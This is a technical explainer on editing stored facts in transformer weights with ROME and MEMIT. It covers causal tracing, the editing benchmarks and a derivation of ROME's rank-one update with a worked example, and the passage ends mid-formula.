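# Editing facts in transformer weights with ROME and MEMIT, and their inference cost compared with adapter layers

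## Transformer layers, stored facts and how an edit is scored

Knowledge editing means changing a specific fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A language model learns facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of those facts are wrong and others go out of date, but retraining a large model to fix one costs too much. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the task and proposed a first set of measures for it. In one of its examples, a model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit had to change that answer to "Windhoek" without changing the model's other answers.

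ROME and MEMIT are methods from 2022 for editing facts in a transformer's weights, developed by overlapping teams at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which writes thousands at once. Both are locate-and-edit methods, which pick the layers thought to recall a fact and then compute a change to their weights. The edited model keeps the same number and arrangement of weights. Adapter layers, by contrast, add small networks that must run every time the model does.

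### The running sum inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector called the hidden state. In GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which the ROME team did most of its work, that vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer adds two terms to it:

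h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information from one token to another, and in these models it moves information forwards only, from earlier tokens to later ones. The term m(l) comes from the MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer), which processes each token separately:

m(l) = W σ( U γ( h(l−1) + a(l) ) )

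First, γ rescales the vector to a standard size. The up-projection matrix U then expands it, usually fourfold, and the nonlinearity σ sends negative entries to zero or close to it. Finally, the down-projection matrix W brings the result back to the width of the hidden state. ROME and MEMIT change W. Some models, such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, compute attention and MLP in parallel, so a(l) drops out of the MLP's input. This difference doesn't affect anything below.

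Because every layer only adds, the last hidden state is a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + … + a(L) + m(1) + … + m(L)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A change to a single m(l) therefore affects the output both directly, through the sum, and indirectly, because every later layer takes the altered sum as its input.

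GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the last token of "Space Needle" can reflect the subject and anything before it, but not the words that follow. If an MLP layer adds facts about the Needle at that token, it does so independently of the words "is located in", and attention must then carry the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

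### A matrix as a memory

How could a matrix hold a fact? An old answer comes from Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and James Anderson published a related model in the same year. Suppose there are pairs of vectors, a key q and some data x for each. Multiply the column x by the row qᵀ, which gives a matrix, and add up the matrices from all the pairs:

M = x₁q₁ᵀ + x₂q₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying M by q₁ gives x₁ times the squared length of q₁, plus x₂ times the overlap between q₂ and q₁, and so on. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the overlaps are zero and the result is exactly x₁. If q₁ overlaps with other keys, the result also includes multiples of the data stored under those keys.

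A better choice of matrix takes the overlaps into account. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, and look for the W that makes WK as close to V as possible in total squared error. This is ordinary least squares. The solution satisfies the normal equation

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

which one can also write as W = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. As long as the keys are linearly independent, every value comes back exactly. Once there are more keys than a key has entries, that is no longer possible, and W returns the best compromise.

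Meng and colleagues propose treating the W of an MLP layer as a memory of this kind. The key is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector W returns. (Attention's "keys" and "values" are unrelated.) To place the Space Needle in Paris, an edit must make W return a different value for the Needle's key while changing the other pairs as little as possible.

This is a fairly strong hypothesis about trained networks. W came from gradient descent on next-token prediction, not from solving a least-squares problem over a list of facts. The derivation of MEMIT nonetheless assumes that pretraining left W at the least-squares optimum, because Meng and colleagues need this assumption to get a clean formula.

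There is an earlier key–value account of the same layers, and it uses the same two words for different things. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and they wrote such a layer as a sum over its neurons:

m = σ(x·k₁) v₁ + σ(x·k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the layer's input, kᵢ is a row of U and vᵢ is the matching column of W. Each neuron is one memory. Its key detects a pattern in the text, and its value raises the probability of certain next tokens. To test this, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text prefixes that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as phrases ending in "substitutes" in a low layer or passages about television shows in a high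 one.

Both accounts use the same arithmetic but differ over the unit of storage. Geva and colleagues treat a key as a fixed row of weights belonging to one neuron, while the ROME team treats it as the full list of thousands of neuron activations that a subject produces. An editing method based on the per-neuron account finds a few neurons and changes those, as Knowledge Neurons does. One based on the matrix account makes a small change spread over all of W.

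Some of Geva and colleagues' measurements fit the matrix account rather well. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Storing each fact in a single neuron would not obviously produce these results. The per-neuron account is still used, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which starts from the same sum.

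### One fact and four tests

Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The running example is an edit that replaces (Space Needle, is in, Seattle) with (Space Needle, is in, Paris). In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) state that the edited model should give the new answer for inputs within the scope of the edit and the old model's answer for all other inputs.

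The hard part is deciding where the scope ends, and the usual measures probe it at different distances from the edited sentence.

| Measure | Test prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (reliability) | The Space Needle is located in the city of | Paris |
| Generalisation | Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Specificity (locality) | Pike Place Market is located in the city of | Seattle, as before |
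| Portability | In which country does the Space Needle stand? | France |

Efficacy is the easiest to achieve because it is tested on the same prompt that was used to make the edit. Generalisation tests detect an edit that produces "Paris" for only one wording. Specificity tests detect the opposite failure, in which the model also places other Seattle locations in Paris. It is easy to improve one of these two scores by making the other worse.

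Specificity also has more than one definition, which can mislead readers who compare scores across papers. Yao and colleagues measure how often the edited model gives the same answer to an unrelated question as the old model, whether or not that answer is right. On GPT-J, ROME scores 99.19% by this measure on questions from the zsRE test set. Meng and colleagues also use zsRE questions, but they measure how often the edited model gets the unrelated fact right. On GPT-2 XL, the model scores 24.2% both before and after editing with ROME, so the low score is not a sign that the edit did damage.

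Yao and colleagues added portability, the last of the measures, because many of the paraphrases in use came from translating a sentence into another language and back, which often changes only a word or two. Their questions replace the subject with an alias, reverse the relation, or ask for something one step further on, like the country in the table. Reversal only makes sense for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. The Space Needle edit has no clean reverse question because Paris has thousands of buildings. Even where a reverse question exists, an edited model may well fail it. The ROME and MEMIT papers both report that their edits work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. This is consistent with a value being looked up at the subject's last token, since the reversed sentence doesn't start from that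 subject.

Newer test sets divide the scoring more finely. *UniEdit* (2025), for instance, separately tests whether the model can produce an alias of the new object. But Ren, Song and colleagues find in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) that many studies still leave portability out.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Two test sets dominate the field, and *MetaKE* (2026) shows them still in service as standard benchmarks.

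Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built the older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to train systems that pull facts out of sentences. Crowd workers wrote question templates such as "What did x do for a living?" for relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. 1,192 templates for 120 relations remained after checking, and filling in names gave over 30 million examples. De Cao and colleagues were the first to use the set for editing. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, added a randomly drawn, unrelated question to each record.

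A zsRE record has a question with its true answer, a rephrasing of that question, and an unrelated question. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", about a Swiss tank, and the answer is 1958. The unrelated question is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia. The ROME paper used 10,000 such records and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top answer.

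That is a strict criterion for success, but zsRE detects damage poorly. Across all the editors in the ROME paper, from crude to careful, specificity stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%. Meng and colleagues explain that an edit mostly harms closely related subjects, and a random question is rarely about one. Using true facts is another weakness, because the model may already answer correctly. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on efficacy.

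CounterFact is designed to deal with both problems. It has 21,919 records, each containing a false fact to write into the model, to which the unedited model tends to give a low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrased prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is also true. Here they are other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. Their internal representations should be close to that of Gazi University, so an imprecise edit is likely to make the model place them in Glasgow too.

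In CounterFact, an edit passes if the new object is more probable than the old one, and a neighbour prompt passes if the old object is still more probable than the new one. Unlike in zsRE, the correct object does not have to be the model's top prediction. If the model gives Paris 2%, Seattle 1% and some third word 30%, the Space Needle edit succeeds under CounterFact but fails under zsRE. CounterFact's records also include prompts for generating longer text, which can be checked for repetition and consistency. Results on generated text can differ considerably from results on the probability comparisons.

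Both teams compare their editors with the same two baselines, fine-tuning and MEND. Fine-tuning continues ordinary gradient training on the new fact and tends to overfit when given a single example. MEND, a hypernetwork editor by Mitchell and colleagues, uses small networks trained beforehand on many sample edits to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight change.

To rank editors on CounterFact, the ROME and MEMIT papers combine efficacy, generalisation and specificity into one score, their harmonic mean:

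S = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/generalisation + 1/specificity)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. The ROME team trained one version of MEND on CounterFact, and on GPT-2 XL it reached 100% efficacy and 97.0% generalisation, but only 5.5% specificity. The ordinary average of these is 67.5 and the harmonic mean is 14.9, which seems fairer for an editor that overwrites nearly all the neighbours. The unedited model scores higher, at 30.5, because it already prefers the false object in about a fifth of cases. A score of 100 is not a realistic target, because the unedited model passes only 78.1% of the neighbour prompts. An editor with perfect efficacy and generalisation that did no harm to the neighbours would therefore score about 91. The formula does not include portability.

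## Causal tracing: finding the layers that recall a fact

To edit a fact with ROME, such as changing the Space Needle's location to Paris, researchers must first choose which of GPT-2 XL's 48 down-projection matrices to change. Meng and colleagues based that choice on causal tracing, an experiment that corrupts the model's representation of the subject and then tests which internal states can restore the answer. Later papers also call the technique causal mediation analysis or activation patching.

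### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher stores the hidden state at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The model can still read "is in downtown" but has largely lost what the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" usually drops.
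3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the noise stays in place, but at one chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Repeating the third run for each token and layer produces a grid of results. Meng and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with ten noise samples per prompt and averaged. Two differences in the probability P of the correct object summarise the outcome:

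total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 80% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 75 percentage points. If restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 15 raises the probability to 50%, that state has an indirect effect of 45 points, or 60% of the total effect. Restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 40 might raise the probability to only 7%, an indirect effect of 2 points, because attention has by then already carried information from the noisy states to the end of the prompt.

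Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. For instance, restoring the last state at the prompt's final token always brings back the full 80%. Because the hidden state is a running sum, the state after layer 15 includes everything that earlier layers added. A high indirect effect there means that the information is present at that point, but an earlier layer may have supplied it.

### The experiment on GPT-2 XL

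For the main experiment, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL complete prompts from CounterFact and kept the texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They sampled 1,000 of these, so the model knew every fact in the test. The correct object's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and the reported average total effect is 18.6 percentage points.

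Indirect effects were high in the last layers at the prompt's final token, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there. They were also high in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where restoring a single hidden state recovered 8.7 points on average at the peak, layer 15 (counting from 0).

The team then restored the outputs of attention and of the MLPs separately, to see which had put the information there. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, which suggests that no single MLP layer supplies enough of a typical fact to bring the answer back. They therefore restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, with its largest effect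 around layer 32.

Individual facts depart from these averages. When the best layer was chosen separately for each fact, restoring one state at the subject's last token raised the probability to 19.5%, a gain of about 11 points, compared with 8.7 when one layer was used for all facts. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player. In a few cases no token of the subject stood out. The overall pattern recurred in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the peak layer differed between models.

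### Freezing the MLP layers

A restored state might help because it already contains the fact, or because it contains only a clean version of the subject's name, which later MLP layers use to retrieve the fact. Ordinary tracing can't distinguish these cases.

Meng and colleagues therefore ran a variant in which later MLP layers could not respond to the restored state. They recorded the MLP outputs at the subject's last token during the corrupted run, then held them at those values while restoring a clean state at the same token. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring one in the higher layers helped about as much as before. The early states had evidently depended on MLP layers further up, whose output the higher-layer states already included. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change.

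This is better evidence for the MLP layers than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6, because it bears on where the model recalls a fact from a name, not only where the result can be found.

Meng and colleagues used the same test to choose which layers MEMIT edits in GPT-J. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly and plotted the indirect effect of each state at the subject's last token, with and without frozen MLPs. The gap between the two curves was wide but shrank after layer 8, and they chose layers 3 to 8, where it was widest. Attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect, which they attribute to combining several tokens into one name, but freezing attention did not shift the curve. When they later tried other sets of layers, edits to late MLPs with low tracing effects did considerably worse.

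### The localisation hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed from the GPT-2 XL results that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive an encoding of the subject at its last token and add remembered properties to the running sum. They suggested that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. This hypothesis places a fact in a specific module type (the MLP), depth (the middle layers) and text position (the subject's last token).

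More boldly, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also conjectures that the order of the middle layers hardly matters and that any one of them could store any fact. Something like this has to be true for ROME to work, because ROME writes a whole fact into one layer even though tracing showed recall spread over many.

As a check, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tests ROME at different combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, next to the centre of the MLP peak at layer 17. The match is impressive, but both results are averages over many facts.

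The traces are also less stable than they first looked. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern with other noise distributions and when they also corrupted the token after the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead swapped the subject for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of prompts, the clear MLP peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL nearly vanished. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high, depending on the window size. They suspect that noisy embeddings push the model into states that don't occur in normal use, though they don't call the earlier results illusory. Restoring several adjacent layers together, as the ROME team did, also gave a sharper peak than restoring each one alone and adding up the effects.

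The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing and editing facts, tracing pointed to layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 16, 12 and 20. The prompts behind layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the clean states of the subject were identical. The four-layer gap must therefore come from how the rest of each prompt used those states, or from the random noise. A handful of examples is limited evidence, but these results are a problem for an editor that must pick one layer.

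### Does a strong trace predict a good edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the strength of a fact's tracing effect in a layer predicts how well an edit to that layer works. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

Hase and colleagues took a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs at every layer, in windows of five layers, as a share of the total effect (the 60% in the made-up example above). For many facts, the effect peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that MEMIT edits (layers 4–9 in their numbering, which starts at 1).

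Next they used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score. With p as the probability of the new object, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 90% scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains, and repeated this for paraphrases of the edited prompt and for neighbouring subjects.

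| Score | Explained by layer alone | By tracing effect alone | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite (edited prompt) | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The 94.7% is easy to overinterpret because it presumably comes mostly from the contrast between the last layer, layer 28, and all the others. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except layer 28. No attention comes after that layer to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt, so an edit there has almost no way to work. At the other layers, the scores were so close to the maximum that there was little variation left for tracing to explain.

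Paraphrase scores are a fairer test because they vary more. Tracing still adds only 2.4 percentage points there to what the choice of layer explains. The negative result about tracing therefore holds for paraphrases too, but the claim that the choice of layer explains nearly everything applies only to the edited prompt.

Hase and colleagues tried to recover the connection with other editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other editors, including MEMIT and fine-tuning. The task closest to tracing, which they call Fact Forcing, required the edit to make the model give the true answer from a noisy subject. Tracing did best on this task, but added at most 3.2 points to the explained variation. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

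Tracing was no more useful for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. The team examined these facts separately to address the possible objection that every layer holds a piece of each fact.

### Mediating recall and being a good place to edit

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little because it overrides the stored fact. Since every layer adds to the same running sum, a change at layer 6 can push towards "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add in favour of "Seattle". They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

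This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact. Both teams cite the same 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, but Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. Hase and colleagues left their override hypothesis for others to test.

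The dispute is clearer if two claims are kept separate. The claim that a layer mediates recall is about the unedited model, and means that interfering with the layer changes whether the model produces the old fact. The claim that a layer is the best one to edit compares possible changes to W, and depends on how well each change installs a new fact and spares the others. A layer that plays no part in recalling the old fact, Seattle, may still be able to store the new one, Paris. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing has taught researchers something about recall, including the importance of the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average when applied at that token.

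A successful edit is also unreliable evidence of where a fact is stored. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a case in which 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads seemed to control whether it answered truthfully. The best possible edit at those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did, but the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as effective. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own. The result doesn't carry over directly to ROME, which edits specific facts in MLP layers rather than truthfulness in attention heads. But it weakens the argument that ROME's success in the middle layers confirms that facts are stored there.

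A different reply is that localisation can help editing, but causal tracing locates the wrong components. According to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), tracing mostly selects components that extract an answer and turn it into output, and selects a smaller share of those that look the fact up. Edits to the lookup components were more robust. If that is right, Hase and colleagues' result is evidence only against causal tracing, and locating a fact before editing it could still help. However, the paper uses its own classification of components as "lookup" or "extraction", so the comparison is not entirely neutral.

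*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the subject's last token still has the strongest effects in GPT-J, two Qwen models and Llama 3, but the layer where those effects peak varies more. For knowledge of general rules in GPT-J, effects peaked at layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions and at layers 13–15 for concrete instances.

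*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison of tracing effects and edit success to models that fill in hidden tokens in flexible order instead of left to right. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working well past the layers where tracing effects had faded. Both correlations are between averaged curves, as in the ROME team's comparison, so the 0.98 does not contradict the near-zero correlations that Hase and colleagues found for individual facts.

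Despite this argument, *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing on 100 CounterFact prompts per model to pick the layers for MEMIT. It also shows that one has to repeat the tracing after further training, because the peak causal effect in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

### Golden layers

If a fact's own trace doesn't help to choose its layer, perhaps one layer can be used for every fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this by editing each fact at every layer in turn. They then compared the results from each fact's best layer with those from the best single layer for the whole test set. They mainly used R-ROME, a version of ROME that copes better with repeated edits, on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with five test sets.

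Editing the same layer for every fact usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL reached 98.7% efficacy with a fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical statements, where Gemma3 scored 85.4% with the fixed layer and 93.0% with individual ones. The difference was statistically significant in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and test set, but it was often too small to matter.

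Datta and colleagues call such layers golden, and conclude that they depend much more on the model than on the data. For GPT-2 XL, the best layers for efficacy were between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, where the ROME team's traces had also peaked. The best layer varied more in the other models. In Gemma3 it ranged from 13 to 35, although many layers were nearly tied.

The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer, 47, was best for specificity alone, because edits there have almost no effect and so leave other facts unchanged.

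Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). It needs a small sample of facts and makes no edits. For each fact it computes two gradients with respect to the weights of layer L, one for the loss on the old answer and one for the loss on the new answer. (The loss is low when the model finds an answer likely, and its gradient gives the direction in which it changes fastest.) The layer's score is the sum of their inner products over all facts in the sample:

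score(L) = Σ g_L(old) · g_L(new)

LGA discards layers with outlying scores and picks the layer with the highest remaining score. A high score requires both gradients to be large and to point in similar directions. To a first approximation, lowering the loss on the new answer by δ takes a weight change of size δ/‖g_L(new)‖, so a larger gradient means a smaller change is enough. A smaller change should do less damage to other knowledge. ROME does not update weights by following this gradient, so the argument motivates LGA but does not prove that it finds ROME's best layer.

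The comparison on zsRE with R-ROME includes layers picked at random, averaged over three draws.

| Model | Layer chosen by | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | chance | 85.4% | 59.2% | 97.0% |
| | causal tracing | 96.7% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| | LGA | 98.5% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | chance | 95.8% | 81.2% | 98.9% |
| | causal tracing | 95.9% | 88.6% | 99.2% |
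| | LGA | 96.3% | 89.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | chance | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| | causal tracing | 85.8% | 70.4% | 94.2% |
| | LGA | 95.4% | 88.0% | 77.4% |

Causal tracing beats chance on GPT-2 XL by more than 15 points on paraphrases. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because tracing averaged over many facts can identify a workable region of a model to edit, even though the trace of a single fact doesn't help locate where to edit that fact.

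LGA improves on tracing in most rows, but on Gemma3 the gain comes with a drop in specificity from 94.2% to 77.4%, so the layer from tracing is a better choice for anyone who mainly wants to protect other facts. LGA still scores higher on Datta and colleagues' overall measure, which also includes portability (0.78 against 0.75).

On GPT-2 XL, LGA's average advantage over tracing in that overall score is only 1.94% across editors and test sets. But on WikiRecent, a set of recent facts, an older gradient method called SaLEM beat both on GPT-2 XL, and tracing was narrowly ahead on LLaMA2. LGA's clearer benefit is speed. On GPT-2 XL, it ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than editing at every layer, while causal tracing sometimes took about as long as the brute-force search it was supposed to replace.

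## ROME: writing one fact with a rank-one update

After choosing a layer, ROME computes a key that stands for the subject, a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and a change to W that makes it map the key to the value. In GPT-2 XL, the key has 6,400 entries and the value has 1,600, so W is a 1,600 × 6,400 matrix. Only the value requires gradient descent, during which the model's weights stay frozen.

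### Step one: a key for the subject

Because of attention, the key at the subject's last token depends on the words before it, but not on the words after it. "Needle" therefore has one key when "Space Needle" opens a text and a slightly different one when the name appears halfway through a paragraph about Seattle. An edit fitted to only one of these keys might not work in other contexts.

Meng and colleagues deal with this by averaging. The model generates N short random texts x₁, x₂ and so on, each text goes in front of the subject s, and the key is the mean of the results:

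k = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

The main text of the ROME paper gives N as 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix describes 20 prefixes, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. The discrepancy hardly matters, since increasing the number from 20 to 60 left the overall CounterFact score at 89.2. Removing the prefixes lowered it to 86.1.

### Step two: a value that produces the new object

What should W return for this key? Nobody knows in advance which 1,600 numbers mean "is in Paris" to the later layers, so ROME searches for them. It puts a trial vector z in place of the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token, runs the rest of the model as usual, and adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce this loss:

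L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z[ o | xⱼ + p ] + λ · KL( P_z[ · | p′ ] ‖ P[ · | p′ ] )

P is the original model's probability, and P_z is its probability with z in place. In the first term, o is the new object, "Paris", and p is the edit prompt, "The Space Needle is located in the city of". This term is averaged over the random prefixes and falls as "Paris" becomes more probable after the prompt.

The second term uses a different prompt, p′, of the form "{subject} is a". KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The term penalises any z that changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a", where a sensible continuation might be "tower". Without it, the search could choose a z that makes the model predict "Paris" but also treat the Space Needle as something else, such as a French restaurant. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift,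 and they set the weight λ to 100.

The search takes at most 20 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. If the KL term were zero, "Paris" would have a probability of about 95% at that loss. The target is therefore near certainty, well beyond the point where "Paris" becomes more likely than "Seattle".

A single prompt does little to protect the other facts the model stores about a subject. The new value replaces the layer's whole output at that token, including anything the layer used to add about the Needle's height or architect. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text in one sample saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J more reliably continued to describe Sonic Drift 2 as a game.

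### Step three: the constrained least-squares solution

The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k = v. That is only 1,600 equations for about 10 million entries, so a great many matrices would do. ROME picks the one that best preserves the pairs already in memory:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

The columns of K and V are the existing keys and values. This is ordinary least squares with an equality constraint, and Lagrange multipliers solve it. Let Λ be a column vector with one entry for each equation in the constraint, and define

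L = ½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k − v)

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

The old matrix satisfies the normal equation WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting it removes V, and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ

Since C is symmetric, multiplying on the right by its inverse gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k and require the result to be v. The product (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number, so one can divide by it:

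Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the residual, the gap between the value W should return and the one it returns now. The update is one column times one row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA. In GPT-2 XL, 8,000 numbers determine the change to all 10 million weights in W.

V no longer appears in the update, so ROME needs no list of the facts in the layer. It needs only C, the key covariance, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 keys, taken from every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, not just from names. Each layer's estimate can be reused for every later edit. C can be either a sum or an average over the sample, because any constant factor cancels between Λ and C⁻¹k.

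The subtraction step relies on the doubtful assumption that training left W at a least-squares optimum, but ROME does not need it. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) replace V with WK, the matrix's current outputs, and minimise ‖W′K − WK‖². The normal equation then holds automatically, and the same formula follows. Under this reading, ROME preserves whatever W currently does, whether or not that amounts to storing facts, which seems much easier to defend. They also note that C is invertible as long as the sample contains as many independent keys as a key has entries. GPT-2 XL needs 6,400, far fewer than the 100,000 in the sample.

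### A worked example

Vectors with two entries are enough to show what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, and let

C = diag(4, 1), k = (1, 1), v = (1, 3)

This C could come from a text sample in which the key (1, 0) occurred four times and the key (0, 1) once, so the layer uses the first direction more often than the second.

At present W returns (1, 1) for k, so the residual is (0, 2). The other pieces are

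C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

Multiplying the column Λ by the row (0.25, 1) gives an update with rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6). The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6), and it maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required.

Ignoring C is the same as replacing it with the identity. The denominator becomes 2, Λ becomes (0, 1), and the second row of the update is (1, 1). The resulting matrix also maps k to v, but its outputs for the other keys are different.

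| | With C | C ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Second row of the update | (0.4, 1.6) | (1, 1) |
| Change in the output for (1, 0), which occurs four times | 0.4 | 1 |
| Change in the output for (0, 1), which occurs once | 1.6 | 1 |
| Total squared disturbance over the five keys | 3.2 | 5 |

The update that ignores C has a smaller sum of squared entries (2 against 2.72) but does more harm. C shifts the change from directions that ordinary text uses constantly to directions it rarely uses. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) similarly describes ROME as an update that favours the directions where it least disturbs stored associations.

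The formula also gives the effect on any other key q. The output for q changes by the residual multiplied by

share(q) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

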